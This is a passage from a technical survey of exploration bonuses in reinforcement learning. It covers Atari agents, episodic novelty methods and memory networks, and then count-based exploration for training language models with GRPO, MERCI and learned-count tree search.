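| *Freeway* | 30 | 34 | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,351 | 21,068 | 19,214 | 20,875 | 19,489 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 3,000 | 9,352 | 12,437 | 9,429 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6,464 | 0 | 18,756 | 46,735 | 7,821 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 40,700 | 79,716 | 100,799 | 100,775 |
| *Solaris* | 12,327 | 67,306 | 44,200 | 28,176 | 28,386 |
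| *Venture* | 1,188 | 2,259 | 2,624 | 2,860 | 2,583 |

On *Freeway*, *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, the agent without a bonus beat Agent57, and on *Venture* the difference was smaller than the spread between Agent57's runs. This agrees with Taïga and colleagues' finding that most of the supposedly hard games do not need a bonus if the agent learns well enough. But three games still needed something more, even with very long training.

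### The same bonus, 200 times faster

Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, started from Agent57 and looked for whatever was slowing it down. Their agent, MEME, beat the human score on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or 505 million when the emulator repeated actions. It kept Never Give Up's bonus. The improvements were almost all in how the agent learns values:

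- Agents descended from DQN usually compute their learning targets with an older copy of the network. This is stable, but news of a reward spreads slowly. MEME uses the current network and ignores any update that would push its estimate still further from the old copy's when the two are already far apart.
- Agent57 learns from sequences of steps with Retrace, which often cuts them short. MEME's rule tolerates actions that are nearly as good as the best one, so it cuts less often.
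- Every one of the 32 policies learns from all the data, not just from the episodes it played itself.
- A deeper network and a separately trained, smoother policy make learning more efficient and stable.

Removing the first of these changes hurt most. The second helped most in games where rewards are sparse and depend on much earlier actions. This result supports what Ostrovski and colleagues suspected in 2017, that Retrace was discarding the lucky sequences an exploring agent most needs.

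After a billion frames, Agent57 averaged 200 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and MEME averaged 12,437. Both agents used the same kind of bonus, so the difference comes from how quickly they turned rare discoveries into better behaviour. The researchers tuned MEME on eight games that included *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, so its scores there may somewhat overstate its performance. Its *Pitfall!* average with repeated actions is also unreliable because the spread between runs was more than twice the average.

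### A simpler bonus, and the standing in 2026

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) drops the episodic memory and the family of policies. Its agent predicts the features of its own observations up to eight steps ahead. A slowly updated copy of the feature network provides the targets, and the prediction error serves as both the training signal and the bonus.

*BYOL-Explore* tested its agent on ten Atari games chosen for hard exploration, with three runs each. The agent's scores, capped at the human level, averaged close to 100 per cent of that level, ahead of RND, ICM and the same agent without a bonus. Predicting fixed random features instead of learned ones made the agent much worse, although *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* had found random features adequate in 2018. The agent's policy also uses the features trained by the prediction task, so fixed targets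 may have weakened the policy as well as the bonus.

Scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* after 200 million frames of training have changed surprisingly little. With repeated actions, MEME averages 2,890, well below the 5,199 of Rainbow with RND. Wayfarer, a skill-discovering agent from 2026, has a median of 5,108, roughly level with that combination of an old learning algorithm and an old bonus, though the experiments differ in their settings and Taïga and colleagues tuned their bonuses on this game. The much higher scores come from longer training or from resetting the game to a chosen point, as in *Go-Explore*.

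### When every episode is a new world

*Montezuma's Revenge* has the same rooms in every episode, so an agent can count its visits across episodes. Many newer test environments generate a new maze or dungeon for each episode. If the agent counts whole observations there, almost every count is zero, as with raw Atari frames. If it counts positions, a cell may have 10,000 visits from earlier mazes even though the agent has not yet visited it in this one. Either way, the count does not help the agent search the current maze.

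Three methods measure novelty at least partly within the current episode. RIDE, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel introduced in 2020, pays

$$\frac{\lVert\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\rVert}{\sqrt{N_{\text{ep}}(s_{t+1})}},$$

where $\phi$ gives learned features and $N_{\text{ep}}$ counts visits in this episode only. The numerator rewards steps that change a lot, such as opening a door, and the denominator stops the agent from opening and closing the same door all day.

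NovelD combines a lifelong measure with an episodic one. If $w(o)$ is RND's error for an observation, the bonus for moving from $o_t$ to $o_{t+1}$ is

$$\max\bigl(w(o_{t+1})-\alpha\,w(o_t),\,0\bigr)$$

if this is the first visit to $o_{t+1}$ in the episode, and zero otherwise. With $\alpha=0.5$, stepping from a familiar room ($w=0.2$) into an unfamiliar one ($w=1$) pays 0.9. Moving on inside the unfamiliar room pays 0.5, and stepping back pays nothing. The agent therefore earns most at the border between what it knows and what it does not.

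Exact episodic counts have a familiar weakness. If the screen shows a clock, no observation ever repeats, so RIDE's count stays at 1 and NovelD treats every step as a first visit. E3B, which Henaff and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the count with the elliptical formula. It uses features that an inverse model learns from predicting the agent's actions, which gives them little reason to include the clock. The bonus is

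$$\phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\phi(o_t),$$

where $C$ sums the products $\phi\phi^\top$ over the episode so far, plus $\lambda I$, and starts again at $\lambda I$ in the next episode. When every position has its own feature and $\lambda=1$, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third, and it returns to 1 when the next episode begins. Without the square root, it falls as one over the count. Kolter and Ng's slot-machine trap is less of a threat here because the bonus starts afresh in every episode.

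*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared the two kinds of novelty. Episodic bonuses worked better when episodes had little in common, and global bonuses worked better when episodes had much in common. Combining both was more robust than using either alone. Never Give Up combines the two by multiplying them.

A purely global exploration bonus can work even when the map changes, provided enough of the agent's knowledge carries over. Guo and colleagues tested BYOL-Explore, which uses such a bonus, on eight three-dimensional tasks in which the shapes, colours and positions of objects change every episode. The agent sees only a first-person view and must handle several objects in the right order before it gets any reward. R2D2 earns nothing on any of the tasks, and earlier progress had depended on human demonstrations.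 A single BYOL-Explore agent, trained on all eight tasks together, reached human level on most of them. The skill of handling objects carries over between episodes, so the prediction error can fall for familiar kinds of event even in a room the agent has never seen.

### What the agent can remember

An exploration bonus that leads an agent to a clue is of little use if the agent forgets the clue. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen tested this in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (August 2026) by combining E3B, NovelD or no bonus with six kinds of network. GRU and LSTM are long-established recurrent networks that update a fixed-size internal state at every step. RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer designs for long sequences, and the sixth network has no memory. They trained each combination ten times with PPO, using the same bonus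 scale throughout.

The three tasks require memory for different reasons:

- In MysteryPath, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the whole episode, so it has to remember where it fell.
- In MemoryS13, an object near the start shows which way to turn at a distant junction. The agent sees only three by three cells around it and has to go and look at the object. Guessing succeeds half the time.
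- In TinyReproduce, the agent receives ten symbols in a fixed order and must repeat them backwards. It cannot influence what it sees.

The table gives the average success rate without a bonus and with E3B, when the agent is rewarded only for success.

| Network | MysteryPath | MemoryS13 | TinyReproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
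| RetNet | 0.16 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.91 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.33 → 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 → 0.34 | 0.86 → 0.76 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| No memory | 0.06 → 0.00 | 0.35 → 0.50 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

In MemoryS13, the agent only has to remember which of two objects it saw, and any of the recurrent networks can do that. The E3B bonus determines whether the agent goes to look, so it takes the GRU from guessing to near-perfect play. The drop for Mamba-2 is within the noise. MysteryPath requires much more memory, and the bonus helps more when the network can retain more. TinyReproduce has nothing to explore, and the bonus changes almost nothing. On MysteryPath, E3B is nearly useless with a GRU but very effective with GatedDeltaNet, so a comparison that used only one of these networks would have been misleading.

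The researchers then changed the rewards in MysteryPath. In one version, every wrong step carried a penalty of 1/128. This doesn't affect a perfect agent, which never steps off the path. Without a bonus, all six networks ended with a success rate of zero. The agents had learned to stay on cells already found to be safe until the episode ran out, much as a dithering agent in DeepSea learns to avoid the small penalty for moving right. With either bonus, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet recovered to success rates between 0.55 and 0.59. NovelD's average bonus per step was only 0.3 times the penalty, so a bonus doesn't have to exceed the penalty to get an agent exploring again.

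In another version, the agent received a reward of 0.1 for each new step forward along the path. This reward teaches the agent exactly what it has to remember, and RetNet reached 0.75 without any bonus. Adding E3B lowered RetNet's result to 0.61 and the GRU's from 0.31 to 0.18. NovelD, which gives a bonus only on first visits, did less harm and raised GatedDeltaNet's result from 0.67 to 0.82. A 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell gives a reason to expect such interference. Extra reward is certain to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if it has the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state, and neither E3B nor NovelD has that form.

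Frequent rewards don't always make a bonus unnecessary, although Atari's easy games seem to suggest that they do. In another version of MysteryPath, the agent earned a tiny reward for stepping back onto cells it already knew, about as often as it was rewarded in the helpful version. Without a bonus, the five networks with memory fell to between 0.02 and 0.07. Adding E3B brought RetNet back to 0.55 and GatedDeltaNet to 0.62. These are small grids and a single learning algorithm, but the result suggests that a task's need for an exploration bonus depends less on the number of rewards than on whether the agent can learn from them what it has to find out and remember.

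## Do generalised counts help language models explore?

A language model learning to solve maths problems usually gets a reward only at the end of each answer, when a program checks it and gives, for example, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the question plus the text so far. The environment has no randomness, because adding the same token to the same text always produces the same longer text.

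When a language model generates text, states almost never recur. Even with only two plausible tokens at each step, there are about $10^{150}$ possible 500-token answers, so nearly every state visited after the opening words would have a count of 1.

GRPO, a common training method, has the model write a group of answers to the same question and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. If one answer in eight is right, it scores 2.65 and the others −0.38, and training makes the right one more likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Several of the experiments below use DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

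### How training narrows the answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared a GRPO training run with sampling the untrained model the same number of times. At first, the run had solved more of the training questions than the untrained model, but by the end it had solved fewer.

The model also gave fewer distinct answers to questions it had not yet solved. It had received no reward on those questions, so the drop must have come from training on the others. Song and colleagues concluded that the tendency to concentrate on one answer carries over from solved questions to unsolved ones.

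Researchers often measure this loss with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. When *Count Counts* extended a GRPO run from 120 to 260 steps, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.5 to 41.0 per cent, but average pass@k fell by about four points.

### Counting final answers

A model's reasoning can vary endlessly, but it usually leads to a limited number of final answers. Song and colleagues' untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, so an ordinary table can count them. The bonus for answer *a* to question *x* is $1/\sqrt{N(x,a)}$, where $N(x,a)$ is the count of that answer. The update leaves out the tokens of the final answer so that the model cannot learn to collect the bonus by attaching an unusual number to the same reasoning.

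With this bonus, the models solved more training questions, but their test scores did not improve consistently. Song and colleagues suggest that the bonus keeps rewarding answers already known to be wrong. The checker is deterministic, so one try shows whether an answer is right, yet the fourth try at the same answer still gets half the full bonus.

Subtracting 0.5 from the bonus encourages answers that the model has given fewer than four times and discourages those it has given more often. This corrected count consistently improved test scores. A third version ignores history and penalises each answer according to how many others in its group match it. It solved fewer training questions than the corrected count but had similar peak test scores. It also preserved more variety, averaging 5.4 distinct answers per group of eight on unsolved questions, compared with 4.9 for the corrected count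 and 4.8 for plain GRPO.

A memory of past answers therefore helped the model search during training, but a penalty for repetition did about as well on new questions. Both methods need short answers that a program can compare, so neither works for tasks such as writing an essay.

### Measuring novelty in the reasoning

To count lines of reasoning instead, *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried SimHash on sentence embeddings, vectors meant to capture the meaning of a text. SimHash groups vectors into buckets by the angles between them. Most answers fell into the same bucket or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another. *ExTra* (2026) avoids buckets by using the angle between embeddings directly, but still depends on the embeddings to separate different methods.

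In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) used the model's hidden states, which are the vectors it computes before choosing each token. They averaged these vectors over an answer and applied the elliptical bonus to the average.

The first test involved no training. A model wrote a large pool of answers to a question, and the algorithm repeatedly sent the checker the answer with the largest novelty bonus, given those already chosen. The control picked answers at random from the same pool. With a 14-billion-parameter model, choosing by novelty made checking over 50 per cent more efficient on four of five tasks, measured by the number of answers checked to find a correct one.

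Averaging hidden states over all tokens was more than twice as efficient as using only the last token's. Selection didn't help weak models and sometimes made them worse, perhaps because their hidden states are less informative. It also failed to help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look novel without being right, which would make this a text version of the noisy-TV problem.

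For training, they added the bonus to each answer's reward and measured novelty only within the current group of answers. Suppose seven of eight answers have identical feature vectors of length 1, the eighth is perpendicular to them, and $\lambda=1$. The seven then get a bonus of 0.125 each and the eighth gets 0.5. If all eight answers are wrong, GRPO's usual scoring gives the eighth 2.65, the same score a single right answer would get without the bonus, however small the weight on the bonus. The bonus can therefore drive learning on questions where every answer earns the same reward.

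On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the resulting model reached the same pass rate with 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained model did with 256. Another method rewards correct answers more when the model was less likely to write them. Compared with the resulting model, a model trained this way did slightly better with fewer than 64 attempts and worse with more.

### MERCI

MERCI, introduced in *Count Counts* in October 2025, estimates counts over all of training. A second copy of the language model, with a small extra output layer, serves as the coin-flip network. It takes the hidden state at each token as input, and its squared output estimates one over the number of visits to similar states. Before reinforcement learning starts, this network trains on answers from the original model, so common phrases already have high estimated counts.

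MERCI bases its bonus on the uncertainty Bellman equation. Because the next state is always known, only the reward is uncertain, and MERCI uses the network's estimate of $1/N$ as the reward's variance at each token. The bonus is the square root of the summed variances, so *H* steps of variance 1 give $\sqrt H$, whereas adding a separate bonus for each step would give *H*.

The link to the theory is loose in two places. Only the end of an answer earns a reward, so novelty at earlier tokens is a stand-in for uncertainty about reward. The actual formula also divides the sum by the length of the answer before taking the root:

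$$\mathcal B=\sqrt{\frac1l\sum_{i\in I}\frac1d\lVert f_\phi(s_i)\rVert^2},$$

where *l* is the length and *I* the set of tokens that pass the filters. If every token has variance 1 and passes, the bonus is 1 at any length, so the formula measures typical novelty per token rather than accumulated uncertainty.

MERCI filters the tokens in three steps:

1. It keeps the most novel 30 per cent of tokens in each answer (20 per cent for database queries).
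2. It drops isolated tokens and keeps runs of neighbouring ones.
3. It removes material unrelated to the task, such as repetition, rare characters or Python code in maths problems where the model cannot run code.

MERCI then compares each answer's bonus with the group average and sets negative differences to zero. The result can raise a positive GRPO score or shrink a negative one by at most half. In the group with one right answer in eight, a wrong answer's score can rise from −0.38 to no more than −0.19, however novel it is. If all eight answers are wrong, their scores are zero and the bonus adds nothing. MERCI therefore has no direct effect on maths questions that the whole group fails, where exploration is needed most.

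In the maths experiments, MERCI raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across six benchmarks from 40.5 to 42.2 per cent with GRPO and from 42.2 to 44.9 with DAPO. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, learned to write database queries. On Spider, a test set from outside its training data, MERCI raised the accuracy of the model's single best guess from 74.7 to 78.0 per cent with GRPO and from 76.8 to 77.3 with DAPO.

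MERCI recovered only part of the variety lost in GRPO training. On Spider, the chance that at least one of 16 queries was right fell from 94.6 per cent before training to 82.9 per cent after GRPO alone and 85.6 per cent after GRPO with MERCI.

Removing MERCI's third filter, a rule about irrelevant text that a person has to write for each task, lowered average maths accuracy to 38.9 per cent, below GRPO alone. Replacing the theoretically correct sum of variances with a sum of standard deviations gave 41.9 per cent, only 0.3 points below the full method. The filter therefore mattered far more than how MERCI adds up uncertainty.

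### Learned counts in tree search

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial answers and repeatedly chooses which branch to extend. The standard rule picks the branch *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(v,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log(N(v)+1)}{N(v_a)}},$$

where $Q(v,a)$ is the branch's average result so far, $N(v)$ the number of visits to the current node, $N(v_a)$ the number of visits to the branch, and *c* a constant.

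*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* argues that standard tree search counts wordings instead of ideas. In one example, the search has visited branch A eight times and branches B and C once each. It treats B and C as equally unexplored, even though B repeats A's substitution in different words and C uses a different identity.

The paper proves that, in a simplified problem where every losing strategy has ten equivalent wordings, separate counts lead to ten times as much regret as shared counts in the long run. However, the shared rule in the proof is given the groups of equivalent wordings, and the actual searches are short, with at most 24 rounds per question in training and 128 in testing.

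The proposed method, LPC-MCTS, attaches a coin-flip layer to the model's hidden states. It averages the layer's squared outputs over the most novel runs of tokens in a branch, and the reciprocal of that average is the branch's learned count $C(v_a)$. In the selection rule, $C(v_a)$ replaces $N(v_a)$, and the sum of all the branches' learned counts replaces $N(v)$. During training, the method also keeps only the answers with the lowest counts, such as eight out of twelve for maths.

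Compared with standard tree search, using learned counts in both training and testing raised average accuracy on five sets of competition problems from 27.8 to 32.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.1 to 66.5 per cent for Qwen3-4B. On seven question-answering tasks with a search tool, the gains were 2.3 and 1.7 points. The extra layer lengthened training by at most 20 per cent.

Much of the gain in maths came from the search at test time, where switching from visit counts to learned counts raised accuracy by 3.8 and 2.7 points with the same trained model. But the coin-flip layer is frozen during testing, so a branch's count does not rise when the search visits it or a similar branch. The rule then acts as a fixed preference for reasoning that was rare in training, and the regret theorem does not apply to it.

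The learned counts also change how strongly the search explores. With $c=2$, the value listed for the experiments, standard search gives branches with eight, one and one visits exploration terms of 1.1, 3.1 and 3.1. The gap of 2.0 equals the difference in value between a branch that always fails (−1) and one that always succeeds (+1). In another example from the paper, the learned counts are 10.6, 10.9 and 5.4, which give terms of 1.1, 1.1 and 1.6. Learned counts therefore let the search follow its value estimates more closely, and standard search with a smaller *c* might give some of the same gain.

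Direct evidence that branches share counts is modest. After 16 training updates on one branch, the learned count of a sibling with the same reasoning pattern rose by 5.5 per cent, while the count of a sibling with a different pattern fell by 3.2 per cent. The changes are in the expected direction, but a fully shared count would rise as much for the sibling with the same pattern as for the trained branch.

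### Novelty, or just more variety?

The same paper compares models trained with several exploration methods under matched conditions. Its first author also led the work on MERCI, so MERCI was probably tested fairly. The table gives the models' average accuracy when they answer without tree search. Entropy shaping favours randomness in the model's choice of tokens and keeps no record of what the model has written before. IMAGINE gives a bonus based on random network distillation (RND).

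| Training method | Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, Qwen3-4B | Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Search, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 21.6 | 52.0 | 43.7 | 42.2 |
| DAPO with entropy shaping | 23.9 | 53.4 | 44.5 | 43.1 |
| DAPO with IMAGINE | 21.8 | 53.1 | 44.4 | 43.2 |
| DAPO with MERCI | 23.5 | 53.8 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| Tree search, visit counts | 22.3 | 53.3 | 44.2 | 43.3 |
| Tree search, learned counts | 24.3 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 44.3 |

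MERCI beats plain DAPO in all four columns but scores about the same as entropy shaping. In this comparison, estimating what the model has seen before gave no measurable gain over encouraging variety in general. Tree search with learned counts scores highest in every column, by 0.2 to 1.0 points.

Accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B fell by 2.7 points when the researchers removed the selection of low-count answers from training, but by only 1.5 points when they also removed a second component. Differences of this size may be due to chance.

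Dai and colleagues obtained similar gains from two other signals. One bonus is the average surprisal of an answer under the model's own probabilities. With GRPO, it raised average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. Unlike a count bonus, it does not automatically shrink as data accumulate. It gave no gain at a constant weight, and the best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then cut it sharply.

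The other bonus is the disagreement among several value estimates. With 16 estimates, it raised accuracy under PPO from 46.5 to 48.6 per cent. Dai and colleagues proved that this disagreement estimates the elliptical bonus in a linear MDP. In their experiment, the disagreement shrank during training, as a count-based bonus should.

The clearest evidence that novelty itself helps is still Tuyls and colleagues' selection test, which compared choosing answers by novelty with choosing at random from the same pool. None of the training experiments described here has an equivalent control, such as giving bonuses of the same size to randomly chosen answers. These experiments also used models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and in the selection test stronger models benefited more.

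Pass@k, the usual measure, rewards variety directly, so a method can raise it by preserving the range of answers the model already had, without discovering anything. Tuyls and colleagues looked for discovery by computing how probable each trained model's answers were under the original model. Answers from the model trained with GRPO were more probable than the original model's own, while answers from the model trained with the elliptical bonus were less probable. Training with the bonus moved the model away from its usual answers, but an improbable answer may still use a method that the original model could already apply.
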